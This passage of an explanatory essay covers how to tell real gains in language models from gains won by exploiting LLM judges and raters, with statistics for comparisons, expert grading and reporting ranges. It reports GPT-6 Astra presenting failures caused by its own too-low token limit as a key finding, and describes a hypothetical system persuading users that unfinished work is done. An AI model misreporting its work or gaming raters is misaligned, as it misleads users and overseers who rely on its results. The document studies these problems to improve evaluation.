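| Change after DPO, in points | Tulu | Magpie | UltraChat |
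|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judge's score | +8.1 | +22.8 | +4.6 |
| World knowledge | −1.0 | −1.8 | −1.8 |
| Instruction following | +0.7 | +1.9 | −2.0 |
| Safety | +0.4 | +5.0 | +0.6 |

The judge's score rose in all three cases, while world knowledge scores fell slightly. Each instruction-following score has a margin of error of about 3.5 points, so the changes in instruction following could be due to chance. Magpie's safety gain is the only large improvement on the tests.

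The judge's score is a win rate and the others are accuracies, so subtracting one from the other would not show how much of the gain came from exploiting the judge's weaknesses. The tests also measure little of how clearly a model explains things, and clearer explanations may account for some of the extra wins.

Feuer and colleagues also compared rankings of eight leading models. Arena-Hard-Auto's scores correlated at 0.81 with Chatbot Arena's human votes, but only at 0.51 and 0.40 with LiveBench and HELM, two collections of tests with known answers. With only eight models, a measured correlation of 0.51 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.9, so these figures are weak evidence by themselves.

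The researchers got a clearer result by changing the answers. They altered one important fact in every answer from their top-scoring model, and its score from an LLM judge fell by 13%. When they had the original answers rewritten in a sarcastic tone, with instructions to keep the facts, the score fell by 96%. Users would also dislike the sarcasm, but the wrong facts could do them more harm.

### Grading finished work

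Standard tests also leave out much of what makes real work difficult, such as finding the relevant background and deciding what matters. Epoch AI, a group that studies AI progress, therefore gave models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it sets for employees.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models. None met the standard, not even the two with the highest scores on Epoch's index of benchmark results.

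The leading models in an earlier round, published in October 2026, were Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, which both met 65% of the grading criteria on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Hand grading also caught a serious mistake by GPT-6 Astra, which set the token limit in a pilot experiment so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Someone who read only its conclusions could easily have approved them.

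Hand grading takes so long that the number of tasks stays small. The October round had 11, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. If the gap between two models varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 20 points, chance could move the average gap over 11 tasks by about 12 points either way, so an average gap of 10 points could easily be luck.

A score of 65% also doesn't mean the model saves 65% of the work. Hong and colleagues say they would have rejected or revised the output for every one of these tasks if an employee had submitted it. If checking and repairing a draft takes five hours and writing it from scratch takes four, using the draft wastes an hour, however many criteria it meets.

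A small improvement can matter a lot when a system's work is almost acceptable. Epoch removed a simple chart-making task from the test because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now uses AI for part of that work.

The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports progress on the Remote Labor Index, which measures the share of freelance projects where human evaluators judge an AI's work to be at least as good as a paid professional's. The best system scored 2.5% when the index first appeared. Claude Fable 5 later reached 15.8%, compared with 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8.

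Both projects still depend on an evaluator's opinion. Specialists with a detailed standard should be harder to fool than voters on a website, but they may still miss errors in polished work.

### What outcome trials miss

Many outcomes are known too late to help a developer decide whether to launch a system. A business plan may take a year to succeed or fail, and by then the developer will probably have replaced both of the systems being compared. Researchers could instead check whether a bank agrees to finance the plan, but a confident tone may impress a loan officer as easily as a rater.

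Outcomes are also noisy, because users differ in skill and their tasks differ in difficulty. In the invented trial with 1,000 users per system, chance could move the difference in success rates by more than 4 points either way, so the 5-point improvement is only just distinguishable from chance. A small trial that finds no difference in outcomes is therefore poor evidence that the whole rated gain was exploitation. Reducing the margin to 2 points would take about 4,800 users per system. Giving everyone the same tasks and testing their skill beforehand would also help reduce it.

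No single outcome measures everything users need. A programmer may finish sooner but leave code that nobody else can maintain, and a student may complete more homework while learning less. Before the trial, researchers should choose several outcomes, including some that the new system might make worse. If a developer later trains a system on one of these measures, the system may learn to exploit it. For example, a system rewarded for completed tasks might persuade users that unfinished work is done.

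Some help has no result to measure apart from the person's satisfaction. A joke succeeds if the listener enjoys it, and someone who wants company may have no other goal. Even when there is a practical result, satisfaction can be part of the benefit, as in the earlier example of a kind reply about a biopsy.

A user's satisfaction doesn't measure how the AI's advice affects other people. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, the people who might have received an apology couldn't rate the advice.

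## Combining the estimates into one result

A developer who runs several of these tests has to combine the results into one statement about the new model. In the following invented case, the new model wins 62% of 1,000 comparisons without ties, as in earlier examples, but the other figures are new. The developer's target, chosen before collecting any data, is how useful an answer is to the person who asked, as judged by a specialist with time to check it.

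Ordinary raters compared the two systems' original answers, and the developer adjusted their votes for length and formatting. The developer then had a language model rewrite all the answers twice, once in each system's own style and once in a common style, and the raters compared the rewrites. Finally, experts compared the original answers without a time limit.

| Comparison | New model's win rate | Lead over 50% |
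|---|---|---|
| Original answers, ordinary raters | 62% | 12 points |
| The same votes, adjusted for length and formatting | 57% | 7 points |
| Rewritten answers, each in its own style | 61% | 11 points |
| Rewritten answers in one common style | 56% | 6 points |
| Original answers, experts | 54% | 4 points |

On a separate set of 1,000 questions with answer keys, the share of correct answers rose from 60% to 63%.

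### Four points or seven

Adjusting the votes for length and formatting removed 5 of the 12 points, though some of those may have come from useful detail in the longer answers.

Rewriting reduced the new model's lead by 1 point even when each system kept its own style. Using a common style reduced it by 5 more. If the developer adds back the point lost to rewriting itself, the lead is 7 points, the same as after the adjustment. This agreement is mildly reassuring because the two methods have different weaknesses, but neither would remove a lead that came from confident false claims.

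The experts' judgements put the real gain at only 4 points, so the estimates range from 4 to 7 of the 12 points, depending on the method. Averaging them would not give a better estimate, because they measure different things. The experts' figure is the most relevant to the target this developer chose.

The developer also cannot add up the points each method removed, because the methods remove many of the same votes. The adjustment removed 5 points, the common style 5 and the experts 8, for a total of 18, more than the entire 12-point gain.

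The new model's lead with experts is 2 points smaller than its lead in the common style, or 3 points smaller after adding back what the common-style lead lost to rewriting. The gap may come from a weakness in the raters that nobody listed, such as trusting invented sources. It may also reflect different priorities, for example if the experts value completeness and the new model is brief, or it may be chance. Detecting a 2-point difference between two win rates with 80% probability would take about 9,800 comparisons for each rate, if the two were measured on different prompts.

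A cheaper option is to ask the experts why they disagreed with the raters. If the experts mostly point to false claims, the raters were probably fooled. If they mostly wanted more background, the developer has to decide whether users want it too. Having the experts judge some of the common-style answers would also show whether style affects their choices.

### Why the correctness gain stays separate

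The 3-point gain in correctness and the 12-point lead in win rate are measured in different units. A point of correctness means that, on balance, the new model gets one more question in a hundred right than the old one did, while a point of win rate is one comparison in a hundred. Subtracting the gain from the lead therefore doesn't show that the other 9 points are exploitation.

Suppose only the new model is right on 135 of the 1,000 questions, and only the old one on 105. On the other 760, both are right or both are wrong. Raters who always chose the right answer, and split their votes evenly on the 760, would give the new model 135 + 380 = 515 wins. Its win rate would be 1.5 points above 50%, half the 3-point gain in correctness. If raters chose the right answer only 74% of the time, as the Arena voters in an earlier example did, the win rate would be about 0.7 points above 50%.

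The developer can't subtract even 1.5 points from the 12-point lead, because that lead comes from other prompts. Many of those prompts have no single correct answer, and the new model may have improved on them in ways the answer key can't measure. The correctness result belongs beside the win rates as separate evidence that the model has improved. The developer could use the approval identity to split approval on the keyed questions, but would first need raters' verdicts on those answers.

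### How many comparisons are enough

The standard error of a win rate p from n comparisons is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is about 1.6 points for 1,000 comparisons near 50%. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so the experts' 54% is compatible with a true win rate anywhere from about 51% to 57%.

Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, gives a formula for planning such a test:

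n ≈ (z₁ + z₂)² / (4δ²),

where δ is the lead to detect. For the usual 5% significance level, z₁ is 1.96. For 80% *power*, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the lead if it is real, z₂ is 0.84. A 4-point lead then takes 2.8² / (4 × 0.04²) = 1,225 comparisons. With 1,000, the developer had about a 72% chance of detecting it. A 2-point lead takes four times as many comparisons, 4,900. These numbers exclude ties, so if a fifth of comparisons end in a tie, the developer needs about 1,530 prompts to detect a 4-point lead.

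Lee suggests estimating δ from a pilot of 30 to 100 votes. In one example, a 56% win rate in 50 votes implies that 731 votes are needed for 90% power. But with only 50 votes, chance can move the win rate by about 14 points either way, so the true requirement could be under 100 votes or many thousands. A pilot that small can reveal a very large lead, but setting δ to the smallest lead that would affect the decision is safer for planning.

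Lee also warns against treating a failure to detect a difference as evidence that two models are equal. To show that they are nearly equal, the developer should set limits in advance, such as 2 points either way, and check that the whole confidence interval for the difference falls inside them.

### Pairing the questions

If the developer treats the two scores as unrelated, the 3-point gain in correctness has a standard error of about 2.2 points and a 95% interval from about −1 to 7. But both models answered the same questions, and a question that is hard for one is usually hard for the other. Comparing the models question by question removes much of that shared variation.

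Let u be the share of questions that only the new model gets right and v the share that only the old one gets right. The paired standard error is

√((u + v − (u − v)²) / n).

With 13.5% and 10.5%, the standard error is about 1.5 points, and the interval shrinks to roughly 0 to 6. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compares many pairs of models on many benchmarks and gives a rule of thumb that matches this result, which is that the paired standard error of a difference is usually close to the ordinary standard error of one model's score.

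The gain is still borderline, but the developer can make the estimate more precise without finding new questions. A model may answer the same question correctly once and incorrectly the next time, and Wang found that this run-to-run noise usually exceeds the noise from the choice of questions. If it accounts for two thirds of the variance here, averaging five answers per question from each model would cut the standard error to about 1.1 points and narrow the interval to roughly 1 to 5.

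Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against reducing this noise by lowering the model's *temperature*, a setting that controls how random its answers are. A lower temperature changes the model's behaviour, and in one of Miller's examples it triples the part of the variance that repeated answers can't reduce.

### Resampling by prompt

The simple formulas don't cover quantities such as the difference between the adjusted and expert leads, because both leads come from the same prompts. For these, the developer can use a *bootstrap*. The developer draws 1,000 prompts at random from the original 1,000, putting each one back after drawing it, so some appear more than once and others not at all. Each drawn prompt keeps all its results: the ordinary vote, the votes on both rewrites and the expert's choice. The developer then refits the regression, recalculates every lead and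 difference, and repeats the whole process a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the results for each quantity is its 95% confidence interval.

Drawing votes separately would break the links between results for the same prompt. It would also overstate the sample size if several raters judged each prompt, because three votes on one prompt provide less information about other prompts than one vote on each of three prompts.

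The same applies to groups of related prompts. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) asks each question in several paraphrases and resamples whole questions, keeping their paraphrases together. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that allowing for the grouping tripled the standard error. If a few experts make all the comparisons, their individual tastes matter too, so the developer should check how much the result changes when each expert is left out in turn.

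This bootstrap still doesn't account for uncertainty from the choice of judge and instructions. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) found that ordinary standard errors were 53 to 70% too small in two applications that used LLM judges. Collecting more data with the same judge made the intervals less trustworthy, because they narrowed around that judge's result. In a simulation based on Chatbot Arena with 2,000 comparisons, 95% intervals from one judge and one prompt wording contained the average result across judges and wordings only 78% of the time.

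Using several judges helps more than asking one judge repeatedly. On a safety benchmark, Messing estimated that using three judges and three prompt wordings would halve the standard error at nine times the original cost. Adding two more wordings and repeating every call eight times would reduce it only slightly further, at 120 times the original cost. The invented case involves a similar hidden choice of which language model rewrote the answers. Repeating 200 of the rewrites with another model would show whether that choice matters much.

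### Working with a small budget

*LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) uses $5 as an illustrative price for one human judgement. If an expert comparison costs $25, the extra tests in this case would cost:

| Test | Cost |
|---|---|
| Adjusting the existing votes | Almost nothing |
| 1,000 questions with answer keys | Computing time |
| 2,000 comparisons of rewritten answers by ordinary raters | $10,000 |
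| 1,000 comparisons by experts | $25,000 |

Before paying for anything, someone should read about 50 pairs of answers. This takes an afternoon and can reveal truncated answers, repeated openings or an obvious change in tone. The questions with answer keys come next, because a drop in correctness might be enough to settle the decision. Adjusting the existing votes for length and formatting then shows whether these factors could plausibly explain much of the lead.

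The next test to buy depends on who gave the original ratings. If an LLM judge did, it can grade the rewritten answers cheaply, so that test should come before the expert comparisons. If humans did, comparing the rewritten answers would cost $10,000, which could instead pay for 400 expert comparisons. That many comparisons would usually miss a 4-point lead, but the experts could point out false claims. If the target is based on expert judgement, the expert comparisons are probably the better purchase.

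An LLM judge can make an expert budget go further if the developer uses expert labels to correct its scores. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) shows that the share of the budget spent on expert labels should equal the share of the variance that comes from the correction. With 1,000 judge scores and 50 labels, about 90% of the variance came from the correction. If each score costs 10 cents and each label $5, labels account for only 71% of the spending, so the developer should buy more labels.

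The labels must cover both systems' answers. Fiedler warns that when two systems are nearly tied, even a small error left in the correction can make the worse system appear better. A 4-point lead is small enough for this to be a serious risk.

The developer can stop testing when no plausible result from the next test would change the decision. For example, if it would launch the model whether the remaining lead were 4 points or 7, it has no reason to measure the split more precisely.

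### What to fix before seeing the results

Before collecting votes, the developer should write down the target, the smallest lead that matters and the number of comparisons. The plan should also name the surface features in the regression, the common style, the rewriting instructions, the judges, the treatment of ties and the rules for excluding answers. A developer who instead ran five equally good analyses, each with an independent error of 1.6 points, and reported the one with the largest lead would overstate the lead by about 1.9 points on average. The overstatement would usually be smaller because analyses of the same votes share much of their error.

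Choosing among models has the same effect. Messing estimated what a company could gain by entering 27 equally good variants on Chatbot Arena and publishing only the best score. With a median of 163 votes per model, the expected boost was 45 Elo points, enough to raise a 50% win rate to 56%. With 3,464 votes per model, it fell to 10 points.

A written plan gives less protection when the evaluator is a language model. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) points out that a researcher can run a released model repeatedly and try an analysis before promising to use it. The developer can reduce this risk by testing the evaluator's instructions on 200 prompts, finalizing them, and then using 1,000 prompts that nobody on the team has run.

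Some changes will still be necessary. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026) recommends recording what changed, why, and how it affected the results. If the developer also looks for differences between languages or types of task, it should correct for the number of comparisons. The Python library *evalci* (2026) applies this correction across every pair of models, including those a researcher might prefer to leave out.

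The whole procedure should also pass tests on cases with known answers before the developer applies it to the new model. Two samples from the old model should split the votes about evenly. If the developer pads the old model's answers without adding information, the procedure should attribute any gain to presentation. Correcting known errors without changing the style should produce a gain, which the procedure should attribute to content.

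### Reporting the range

A useful report states the range, the reasons for it and what the confidence intervals leave out. For the invented case, it might contain:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Target | Usefulness as judged by specialists with time to check |
| Rated gain | 12 points above even (95% interval 9 to 15), from 1,000 comparisons without ties |
| Lead by expert judgement | 4 points (1 to 7) |
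| Lead in a common style | 6 points (3 to 9), or 7 after adding back the cost of rewriting |
| Lead adjusted for length and formatting | 7 points (3 to 11) |
| Correctness | Up 3 points (0 to 6), on separate questions |
| Assumptions | The rewrites kept every claim; the regression describes the effect of length correctly; the experts' priorities match the target |
| Included in the intervals | The choice of prompts and run-to-run variation |
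| Left out of the intervals | The choice of raters, experts and rewriting model |
| Changes to the plan | Each change, with the result before and after it |

The summary could read: "Raters prefer the new model by 12 points. Between 4 and 7 of those points remain after our checks, and experts put the lead at 4." The range from 4 to 7 comes from the choice of method and is not a confidence interval. With sampling error included, the estimates run from about 1 to 11 points.

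*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on similar questions in general. The second estimate has wider uncertainty intervals because it accounts for chance in which questions were chosen. A developer who wants to predict how well the model will serve users needs the wider intervals and should state in the report that it used them.

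Reporting the result in points is safer than reporting it as a percentage of the gain. The experts' 4-point lead is a third of the 12-point lead, but if the two leads had independent errors, the interval for that share would run from about 6% to 60%. A headline of "33% of the gain is real" would hide nearly all of that uncertainty.

### Signs of a bad decomposition

A reader should be suspicious of a report that gives one exact percentage for exploitation without saying what quantity it estimates, or that calls everything left after a length adjustment "capability". A reader should also be suspicious of a table where parts estimated by different methods add up exactly to the total, because someone has probably calculated one part by subtracting the others from the total.

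Other problems are harder to see without the underlying data. The same judge may have supplied both the training reward and the final grades, or the developer may have corrected both systems' scores using error rates measured on only one. The report may give the number of votes but not the number of prompts, which makes 3,000 votes on 100 prompts look like a large sample. Readers should ask for the results for each prompt and a sample of the original and rewritten answers, so they can repeat the resampling and look for warnings or conditions that the rewriting model removed.
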